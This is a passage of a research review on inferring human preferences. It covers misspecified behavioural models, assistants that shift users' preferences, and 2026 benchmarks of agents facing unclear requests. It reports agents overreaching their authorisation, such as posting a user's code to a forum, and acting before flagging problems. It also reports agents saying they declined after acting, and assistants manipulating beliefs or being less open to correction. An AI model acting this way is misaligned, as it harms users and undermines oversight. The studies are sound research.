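The discouraging theorem covers problems with continuous actions. For any behavioural model and any record of behaviour, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences the assistant gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward function's parameters is more than half the largest possible squared difference.

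Their proof gives the person an odd quirk. Suppose people set a dial for the amount of sugar in their tea, and the assistant has a record of only one choice, at the very sweet end. It infers that this person has a sweet tooth. In fact the person wants almost no sugar but is irrationally attracted to that exact setting. The attraction covers so little of the dial that it hardly affects their overall behaviour, but the one recorded choice falls within it. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the record exactly.

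The encouraging theorem limits the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ* stands for the person's true reward parameters and θ̃ for the ones the assistant infers. The policy π* is how the person actually behaves, and π̃ is how the model predicts someone with the same preferences would behave. The KL divergence on the right measures how far apart the two policies are, averaged over the situations s the person encounters. Halving this divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

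The theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, the condition means that once raising a reward parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Simple cases can violate this, even though it seems natural that making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. In an example from Hong and colleagues, on a three-by-three grid, moving up is the best action when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

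The theorem measures the model's error by comparing the person's behaviour with the model's prediction for someone who wants what the person actually wants. At the snack tray, the person wants fruit but takes doughnuts on 80% of days, while the model predicts that someone who wants fruit would take them on 27%. The KL divergence between those two figures is 0.61, which is a large error. The model still seems accurate because H1 predicts doughnuts on 73% of days, and the divergence between that figure and the person's behaviour is only 0.01. Nobody could have measured the larger error without already knowing what the person wanted.

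Hong and colleagues then tested how the two kinds of error are related in practice. They used three 8-by-4 grids where a goal was worth 3, a nearer stopping point was worth 1, and moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The assistant had to work out which of 64 possible values between 1 and 4 the goal had. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong move, and others cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, the assistant had to work out which of 32 possible positions the pad was in, using 10,000 observations at a time.

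For a test with human data, the researchers trained a policy to imitate the ten players. They then gave the assistant models of the players that mixed this policy with near-perfect play in different proportions. Across all these tests, a more accurate model of the person led to a more accurate inferred reward function, and there was no sign of a small error in the model causing a terrible inference.

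The experiments support this optimistic view better than the theorem does, although each had only one unknown number, so the assistant had few ways to go wrong. Hong and colleagues' theorem limits the model error that a person's false beliefs can cause. With the grid's five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, that limit is 75,000 times the error in the beliefs, which guarantees very little.

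*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a test for whether the Boltzmann model identifies the best policy, assuming unlimited data. It does if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, and takes every action at least occasionally. The reason for their mistakes doesn't matter. Someone who wants fruit and takes it on 11 days in 20 passes the test, but someone who takes it on only 4 fails. A model that assumes perfect choices has no such tolerance for mistakes. A wrong β is harmless in the long run, because the Boltzmann model still ranks all policies correctly.

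In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate study how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one. On their scale, the distance is 0 if the two rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that for the Boltzmann model and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking of policies.

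One reason is that people who are almost indifferent behave alike. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who values a doughnut 0.01 more than fruit takes doughnuts 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes them 49.75% of the time. This isn't very worrying, because neither loses much from getting the wrong snack. But excluding people who are nearly indifferent doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that almost cancel out, leaving a tiny remainder that determines what the person does.

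Even a slightly wrong discount factor can do as much damage. Gains and losses can be added to a person's rewards without changing their behaviour if they cancel out, but they do so for only one discount factor. At 0.99, for example, someone's route stays the same if a stop on the way gains 990 points and moving on one step later loses 1,000, because the later loss is discounted to 990. At 0.98, the loss is discounted to 980, which leaves 10 points in favour of stopping. Larger gains and losses leave a larger remainder, so no mistake in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 on their scale is possible.

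They prove the same result for mistakes about how the world responds to actions. It holds because, as in the apple and banana example, two reward functions with the same average under one set of probabilities can have very different averages under another.

### Knowing roughly how someone goes wrong

Chan and colleagues found that an assistant that knew the type of a person's bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. An assistant that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, discounting the future steeply and planning only a fixed number of steps ahead, also did better than the one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality.

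In the snack tray example, the relevant bias is temptation. Suppose the assistant assumes that seeing a doughnut adds some fixed amount to its appeal, whatever the person really wants. The table shows what the assistant concludes from the same 16 doughnuts and 4 pieces of fruit, starting from even odds.

| Assumed extra pull of a doughnut | Odds after 20 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 163,000 to 1 that they want doughnuts |
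| 1 | 28 to 1 that they want doughnuts |
| 2 | 15 to 1 that they want fruit |
| 3 | 338 to 1 that they want fruit |

For someone who wants fruit but takes doughnuts 80% of the time, the true extra pull of doughnuts is about 2.4. An assistant that assumes 2 or 3 correctly concludes that the person wants fruit, and one that assumes 1 gets it wrong but is much less certain than before. Knowing the type of bias therefore helps a lot, but only if the assistant also has a fair idea of its strength. It can't infer the strength from these choices, because a doughnut lover with an extra pull of 0.4 would choose doughnuts just as often.

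Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one. In a driving simulation with four possible preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their preference, so the assistant's probability for the true one did not rise above its initial 25%. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the assistant typically gave their true preference a probability of about 50%. But the assistant's model of these drivers used their exact planning horizon. Everyone in the study was simulated, so the researchers knew every bias, which nobody does for a real person.

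### Why the results disagree

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single best reward function. Skalse and Abate don't assume this, and object that it is false in most real cases. Their result on discount factors depends on different reward functions producing the same behaviour, an ambiguity that Hong and colleagues set aside.

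The range of possible preferences also differs. Only the goal's value was unknown on Hong and colleagues' grids, so the reward function could not contain large numbers that cancel out. Skalse and Abate let the reward for every step vary. They accept that a narrower range might remove some of their counterexamples, but the designer would then have to make sure it still included the true reward function.

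The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters, so a slight preference for doughnuts and a slight preference for fruit count as nearly the same, while Skalse and Abate's measure treats them as opposites. A small distance on Skalse and Abate's measure also limits how much the person can lose when an assistant acts on the wrong reward function. A small distance between parameters doesn't guarantee this, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that small errors can cause large losses in some environments.

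Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold in every case, whereas the experiments show what happens in a few typical ones. Chan and colleagues also use a low standard when they find that a rough model is often enough. The rough model only has to do better than the Boltzmann model, which in their simulations could be worse than learning nothing.

The optimistic results are probably the better guide for a narrow task with one or two unknown numbers. They are a much weaker guide to an assistant that learns what someone wants from their food, work and money together, because far more combinations of preferences could explain the same behaviour. But an assistant can still make a large error on a narrow task. The assistant at the snack tray had only two hypotheses, and it still inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

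### Pursuing an incomplete objective

Fetching the wrong snack does limited harm, but false certainty can also lead an assistant to take drastic action. Suppose a plan would benefit the person by 1 unit if they prefer doughnuts and harm them by 100,000 units if they prefer fruit. If the assistant puts the odds at 163,000 to 1 in favor of doughnuts, the expected gain is almost 1 unit and the expected loss is about 0.61, so it goes ahead. An assistant this certain also has little reason to accept correction.

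An objective can do harm even if the person cares about everything in it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell consider a person who cares about several features of the world and an assistant whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point the assistant can improve the features in its objective only by taking resources from the features left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out the conditions under which continued optimisation makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad.

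For example, an assistant might plan someone's ten free hours a week. The person values exercise and time with friends, and a week is worth ln(hours of exercise) + ln(hours with friends) to them. The assistant has learned only that they value exercise. When it starts, the person exercises for two hours and sees friends for eight.

| Hours of exercise | Hours with friends | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|
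| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The assistant helps at first, because two hours of exercise was too little. Once the split reaches five hours each, every further change makes the person worse off, even though it scores as an improvement by the assistant's measure. Beyond eight hours of exercise, the person would have been better off without the assistant.

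The value falls without limit because the logarithm does, so no amount of exercise makes up for having no time with friends. If losing that time lowered the value by only a limited amount, the harm would be limited too, though the person could still end up worse off than at the start. If an hour of exercise and an hour with friends were always worth the same, the assistant would do no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the outcome can be better if the person can change the objective while the assistant works, or if the objective refers to the whole state of the world. In the example, someone who reviews the schedule when it reaches five hours each can stop the assistant at the best week. If they wait until the schedule reaches nine hours and one hour, they are worse off than before the assistant started.

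## When people have no single, settled preference to find

Even a perfect model of someone's behaviour can only uncover a preference they already have, and sometimes they have no settled one. People may work out what they want only when somebody asks them, or want something in the moment that they would reject on reflection. An assistant can also change what people want while trying to help them.

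### Answers that depend on the question

In a study published in 1973, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic took pairs of bets to the floor of a Las Vegas casino. This was one pair, with each chip worth 25 cents.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12 chance of 12 chips | 1 in 12 chance of 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 chance of 79 chips | 10 in 12 chance of 5 chips | 9 chips |

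Gamblers first chose between a safe bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. An assistant that inferred these people's preferences from their choices would often have reached a different conclusion from one that used their prices.

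Someone who sticks to such answers can lose money without playing either bet. An experimenter sells them the long shot at their high price, swaps it for the safe bet they prefer, buys that back at their low price and starts again. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reports that some people did stick to them. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the evidence for these reversals, but the reversals remained after they allowed for thirteen possible flaws, including the chance that people behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists.

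The most likely explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win, which is also in money, and don't adjust it far enough. When the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The effect also occurs outside gambling. People choosing between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years took the earlier payment 74% of the time, but priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

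Slovic thinks there is often no answer to whether the choices or the prices show what these people really wanted. When options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people construct their preferences on the spot rather than recalling existing ones, and the method of asking affects the result.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found something similar in six experiments. In one, 55 business students looked at products such as wine and computer accessories. For each product, they said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of all students valued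 the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

The students may not have known much about keyboards, so another experiment used an unpleasant noise, which people could hear before pricing it. The 132 participants listened to a 30-second sample of a high-pitched scream. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, some considered 50 cents, and the rest saw no figure. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for various lengths of time. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, the 50-cent group for 60, and the group that saw no figure for 44. All the groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between the 10-cent and 50-cent groups didn't close over nine rounds.

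Another experiment played noises ten times as long, in either increasing or decreasing order of length. The average payment people asked for depended heavily on the noise's place in the sequence.

| Length of noise | Price when it came first | Price when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 600 seconds | $5.16 | $7.15 |

People seemed to pick a rough price for the first noise, whatever its length, and then adjust it sensibly for later ones. In a further experiment, the first figure participants saw mattered more than the latest one. They saw 10, 50 and 90 cents in ascending or descending order, each with a different noise. Those who started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents for the last noise, while those who started with 10 asked for 45, although they had just seen the 90. An auction didn't remove the influence of the figure people had seen, because bidders moved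 towards the others in their group, who had all seen the same one.

Later evidence suggests that the effect on prices is less dependable than these numbers imply. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found only weak effects for ordinary goods. Even in the original experiments, the anchor figures didn't change where people ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus. But a follow-up to those experiments, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, questions whether people always know if a familiar experience is even pleasant.

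This is a problem for an assistant, which would normally treat consistent answers as good evidence. Suppose one copy of a travel assistant starts by asking whether its user would pay 60 francs to save an hour, and another copy starts with 10 francs. If the user behaves like the people pricing the noise, each copy will get orderly answers and become confident of a different number. Similar questions won't expose the problem. Asking for a choice as well as a price might, and a large gap between the two would be a reason not to trust either very far.

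### Scrolling for longer and enjoying it less

Should a party host refill a bowl of crisps that one guest has nearly emptied? The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to explain why people spend hours on social media and then regret it. Their model treats the temptation of H3 as a second decision-maker inside the person. System 1 reacts impulsively to whatever is on the screen, while system 2 thinks ahead.

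After each post, system 1 wants another with probability p, and the person scrolls on without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 remains interested after each post with probability q, and while it is interested a post is worth v on average. The time spent on a post would be worth W elsewhere. The expected value S of a visit to system 2 and the expected number of posts T are

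$$S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}\qquad\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the posts that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the ones the person scrolled through afterwards. If S would be negative, system 2 avoids the site altogether. Here is what happens when v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| p | q | Posts per visit | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
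| 0.5 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |

A visit of 14 posts can be worth 1 or 7 to the person, and the site can't tell which from the visit's length. If the site makes its posts more tempting, visits get longer and less valuable until, just past 15 posts, the person quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the temptation changes, the longest visits are worth nothing to the person. They assume the site wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes from a mistaken inference, not from greed. They add that a browser plug-in built purely to serve the user would make the same mistake if it had only the same data.

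Tempting posts may also be better, so removing all temptation isn't the best solution. If v rises steadily from 1.5 to 1.9 as p goes from 0 to 1, the person does best at p = 0.5, where a visit is worth 6. But visits are longest near p = 0.9, where they are again worth nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. It seems right for crisps, but less obviously right for someone who plans to work all evening and is later glad that a friend's messages distracted them.

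### Asking people what they want to see

Researchers can at least compare how people scroll with what they say they want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set held the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, chosen largely by predicting what the user would reply to, share or linger over. The other held the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

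Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet users rated its selections only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and they rated its political selections 0.18 lower. Those political tweets expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. So engagement was of some use as a signal overall but misleading about politics, where it favoured tweets that made people angry.

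Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own ratings. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With so few tweets to choose from, this may not show what would happen on a real site, where people might welcome civil posts from opponents. Still, it shows that following what people say they want has drawbacks too. People may also construct their survey answers only when asked, or answer out of a wish to look respectable.

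Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied people's broader values on the same site, now called X. They asked 715 American users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted had an average correlation of −0.15 with users' stated values. The mismatch was worse for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study, the promoted values very slightly matched those of Republicans.

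One possible reason is that people often reply to posts to disagree. The posts that users liked or shared matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched poorly. X may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. This explanation rests on 961 actions by 149 people, and nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, an assistant needs a different behavioural model for each kind of action, so that it doesn't take an angry reply to a post as a sign that the person wants more posts like it.

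### Changing the person instead of serving them

Everything so far, including the snack tray calculation, has treated the person's preferences as fixed, but someone who gets doughnuts every afternoon may come to like them. The assistant will then see more doughnut choices and count them as evidence that it was right all along.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the person a different reward function for each state of mind θ. An action of the assistant can change θ as well as the outside world, so there are several ways to add up how well it did over a period. Two of them are

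$$U_{\text{each moment}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad\qquad U_{\text{start}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The first scores each step by what the person wants at that moment, and the second by what they wanted at the start. Suppose someone values fruit at 1 and a doughnut at 0, but after five days of eating doughnuts values a doughnut at 2 and fruit at 0. These are the totals for two plans over 20 days.

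| Whose preferences count | Fruit every day | Doughnuts every day |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | 20 | 0 |
| The person on each day | 20 | 30 |
| The person at the end | 20 | 40 |

An assistant that scores each day by the person's preferences on that day will, without any intent to manipulate, spend five days giving them a snack they don't want, because the new taste leads to higher scores later. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems which learn to maximise clicks over time are in much the same position, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. In their example, Bob would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes them, he rates each further one at +100, so converting him gives a higher total over three or more steps.

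Going by the preferences people end up with has the same flaw, and makes it worse. In their other example, Alice asks for help with eating healthily. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than continuing to encourage her, and leave her truly satisfied with a bad diet.

An assistant that sticks to a person's initial preferences gains nothing by changing them, which seems safer, but it can gain by keeping them from changing. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the assistant learns his preferences, its objective is best served by continuing to show him conspiracy content so that he never stops believing. A therapy chatbot that learned what Charlie approved of at his first session might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

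Other standards have costs of their own:

- An assistant could go by what the person would have wanted without it. It would have to guess how their life would have gone, and it would get no credit for introducing them to something they came to love.
- It could plan only for today, which removes the reward for spending five days on a new taste. But a short horizon can create other reasons to influence people, such as calming a worry that they ought to act on.
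- It could act only when the person would approve both before and after the change. In the snack example neither plan qualifies, so it would do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or is so cautious that in many situations only inaction counts as best.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is bad. If the person instead started out liking doughnuts, and five days of fruit gave them a strong taste for fruit, the totals would be the same, but many people would call the assistant's plan kind. In other cases, no outcome satisfies the person. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. His assistant could motivate him to try, but he would then wish it hadn't.

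The researchers are still cautiously optimistic. Friends and teachers change what people want all the time, and they usually do it acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to reading preferences from choices because a choice also depends on beliefs. Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. An observer who doesn't know what Romeo believes can't tell from this choice what he wants.

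Even someone with true beliefs may choose for reasons that have little to do with the option itself. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two. An assistant that sees only the choices would conclude that the second apple made the first one worth having. The guest's rule against taking the last apple explains both choices, but that rule isn't about how much they like apples.

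Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) proposes a rule for ranking some options even when a person's choices are inconsistent. One option counts as better for a person than another only if they never choose the other when both are available. If someone orders fruit in the morning but takes a doughnut from the tray, the rule doesn't rank the two. But if they always choose either one over rice cakes, the assistant can conclude that both are better for them than rice cakes. The rule ranks fewer pairs of options as a person's choices become more inconsistent.

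Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to draw more conclusions from the rule by discarding choices that rest on a demonstrable error, such as misreading a label. This works well for labels, but it doesn't tell an assistant whether taking the doughnut was an error, so the assistant still lacks the judgement that behaviour couldn't supply for H1 and H3.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that behavioural economists who correct people's choices for bias tend to picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty human mind. They see no psychological evidence for this agent. Someone with unlimited powers of reasoning might still want cake more when it is at the front of the counter, and it is hard to say what mistake of reasoning they would be making. If they are right, a better behavioural model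 won't find the preference hidden beneath the biases, because there isn't one.

Bernheim answered in *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021) that his approach doesn't need an inner agent. In his view, people form judgements about what is good for them, and those judgements deserve respect unless there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This answers the charge of inventing hidden preferences well, but it helps little when someone fully understands two descriptions of the same options and still responds differently to each.

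### Following the norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that a system that does a particular job should follow the norms that suit that job, and that a general-purpose assistant should try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. They think developers already do something like this without saying so. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, relies on people who compare pairs of answers. These people usually judge which answer is better by standards that suit the task, not by which one they would like for themselves, so the system learns those standards rather than any one person's reward function.

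This approach would make the snack tray problem somewhat less pressing. A good human assistant who couldn't tell whether their employer loved doughnuts or was weak-willed about them would probably follow the standing order, mention the fruit and avoid trying to change the employer's tastes, all without having to decide between H1 and H3. The approach also gives an assistant a reason not to convert Bob, even if he would be grateful afterwards.

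It is hard to decide who should set the norms. People disagree about whether a good assistant should hide the doughnuts from Alice if she asked it to last week but has changed her mind today, so whoever writes the rule makes that choice for her.

Defenders of preferences can grant that people construct many of their answers and still point out how much remains stable. Nearly all the students preferred the keyboard to the trackball, regardless of their social security numbers. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated the casino reversals, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who often face the same choice and notice the results may well have stable preferences about it. Preferences are likely to be least stable for new and complicated decisions, which are also the ones people most want help with.

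Their strongest reply is that the norms of a good assistant mostly refer back to preferences. A travel agent can be honest and discreet, never push the expensive hotel, and still book a terrible holiday for a client who hates flying. The agent can learn from the norms when to ask, how hard to persuade and what to leave alone, but has to learn from the client that they hate flying.

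## What current AI assistants do when a request is unclear

The easiest way for an assistant to find out whether a client hates flying is to ask. To ask at the right moment, it has to notice that a request leaves something open, and not guess. Most assistants are now large language models, often with tools that let them send email or edit files. Several studies from 2026 measured how well they notice what a request leaves open and how well they avoid guessing.

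### Recognising an ambiguous question and answering it anyway

"Who played Annie?" has several right answers, because there are film versions from 1982, 1999 and 2014. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) took 1,000 questions from an existing collection, which labels 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. They asked ten language models to say whether each question was ambiguous and, in a separate test, to answer it.

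Most models did fairly well on the first test, often recognising 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions. In the second test, they nearly always answered without asking for clarification. Even the models that asked most often, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so in only about 5% of the ambiguous cases.

The 60 to 80% figure somewhat overstates how well the models recognize ambiguity. Many of them also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones. The low rate of asking may also be less of a problem than it looks. Su and Cardie had requested an answer, and with a trivia question, naming all three actresses can be more helpful than asking which film the user means. The models were also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, so this is weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

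One result probably does carry over. When the models also received relevant Wikipedia passages, their average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but they asked for clarification even less often. A passage about the 1982 film makes the question easier to answer but doesn't show which film the user meant.

Su and Cardie suspect that training causes the gap between recognising that a request is unclear and asking about it, because training rewards models for answers that human raters find helpful. They didn't test this.

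### Spending an hour on the wrong guess

A wrong guess does more harm when an assistant bases a long piece of work on it. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, studied agents that analyse data. In one task, the agent uses a table of bike rentals to build a model that predicts hourly demand. The original instructions name the column to predict. In the unclear version, that column is renamed "val_1", a new column called "val_2" holds equally plausible invented figures, and the instructions say only to predict the "value". Neither statistical tests nor other language models could reliably identify the real column.

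The researchers made 51 pairs of clear and unclear tasks like this. In another 61 pairs, the unclear version made the column clear but left out how the predictions would be scored. An agent asked whether a photograph contains a cactus, for example, would not know whether to give a probability or a plain yes or no.

Five agents predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63% of the unclear tasks. That is close to what guessing would give, and nobody could expect much better, since the data didn't show which column was right. The agents couldn't ask questions, but they could have ended their reports by saying which column they had assumed and inviting a correction. It is more worrying that no agent did this in more than 4% of runs.

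Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned the ambiguity in its working notes in 64% of the runs that the researchers could assess, but in its final report it never invited the user to change its choice. In the bike task, it concluded that the two columns were casual and registered riders, and predicted their sum. Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly mentioned the ambiguity in its notes in only 2% of runs. When the scoring rule was missing, hardly any agents mentioned this in their notes.

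In another round, the agents could ask one question before they started, and a language model given the missing facts answered truthfully. This recovered much of the performance lost on unclear tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.61 on the clear tasks, 0.32 on the unclear ones, and 0.52 on the unclear ones when it could ask a question. Real users would give vaguer answers, though they might also allow more than one question.

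Stoisser and colleagues then checked whether agents asked questions when a task was unclear and didn't when it was clear. They worded the permission to ask in two ways. In one, they told the agent that it could ask a question. In the stricter one, they told it to ask only if it couldn't work out the task from the instructions and data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. In each cell of this table, the first number is the percentage of unclear tasks in which the agent asked, and the second is the percentage of clear ones. A perfect agent would score 100 / 0.

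| Agent | Column, may ask | Column, ask only if necessary | Scoring rule, may ask | Scoring rule, ask only if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

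With the looser wording, most agents asked questions nearly every time, whether or not anything was missing. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in every task, so its questions did not help identify which tasks were unclear. When the column was already clear, 88% of its questions were about matters of taste.

The stricter wording made all the agents ask less, but it improved their timing only for some gaps. Both Gemini models came close to perfect on the unclear columns, but four of the five agents almost stopped asking about the missing scoring rule. This may be because the agent can see the two unexplained columns, whereas nothing it sees points to a missing scoring rule, so it can carry on with its usual one. If so, a better prompt can fix some of the bad timing, but not the cases where the agent never notices that it is making a choice.

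### Acting when it should hold back

An assistant can look careful just by refusing often. To prevent this, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 pairs of tasks with simulated tools for email, files, bank transfers and the like. One version in each pair is clear and feasible, and the other has a single change that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that decided at random would score at most 25% on average.

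The 17 models averaged 46%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. But only two of the eight task types involve an unclear request. The others test things such as broken tools or conflicting evidence. When a necessary detail was missing, the models averaged 51%. When the request could mean more than one action, they averaged 39%. GLM-5 did best on these ambiguous requests with 53%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33%. Each type has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried them once, so the ranking of individual models could easily change.

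The models scored low on ambiguous requests mostly because they acted too readily. On average, they succeeded on the clear versions 37 percentage points more often than they held back on the ambiguous ones.

When a model completed the clear version of a pair, it was no more likely to hold back on the other version, and if anything slightly less likely. Across all the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash completed 92% of the clear versions but held back on only 44% of the others, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and held back on 79%.

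The models were also no more careful when more was at stake. They correctly held back 58.5% of the time when the task would have changed something, and 61.8% of the time when it only called for information.

Some agents reported the problem only after they had acted. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it either took the action or handed over the result, then told the user that it had declined. In another 18%, the agent did nothing harmful but didn't tell the user that it had stopped or why.

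Liu and colleagues give a flat refusal the same credit as a question. Their scores therefore measure how often agents avoid a bad guess, but not how often they find out what the user wants. An agent that refused every ambiguous request would do well on this test but annoy its users.

### Going beyond what the user authorised

A request can also leave open what the assistant may do. Suppose you ask an agent to find out why your program won't compile and tell it to consult an online forum. You probably want it only to read the forum. In one test run described by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, the agent posted some of the user's sensitive code there from the user's own account, then reported the correct fix.

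Overreach is an action outside what the user authorised. Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overreach and variations on them. For each task, they listed the actions that would count as overreach. The agent could take these actions but never needed them to finish the task. It could also contact a simulated user at any time. This user answered questions and refused anything out of bounds, but never volunteered where the limits were.

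The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. This conclusion is fair only for tasks like the ones they tested. Each task is based on a known case of an agent overreaching and includes some pressure to do so again, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. The measure also misses some overreach because it counts only actions on a list.

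The comparisons between runs are more informative than the overall rate:

- Success was no guide to whether an agent had stayed within bounds. Among the runs that completed the task, 19.1% still included overreach.
- More reasoning made almost no difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.
- In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overreach than malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings, at 23.5% against 17.6%.

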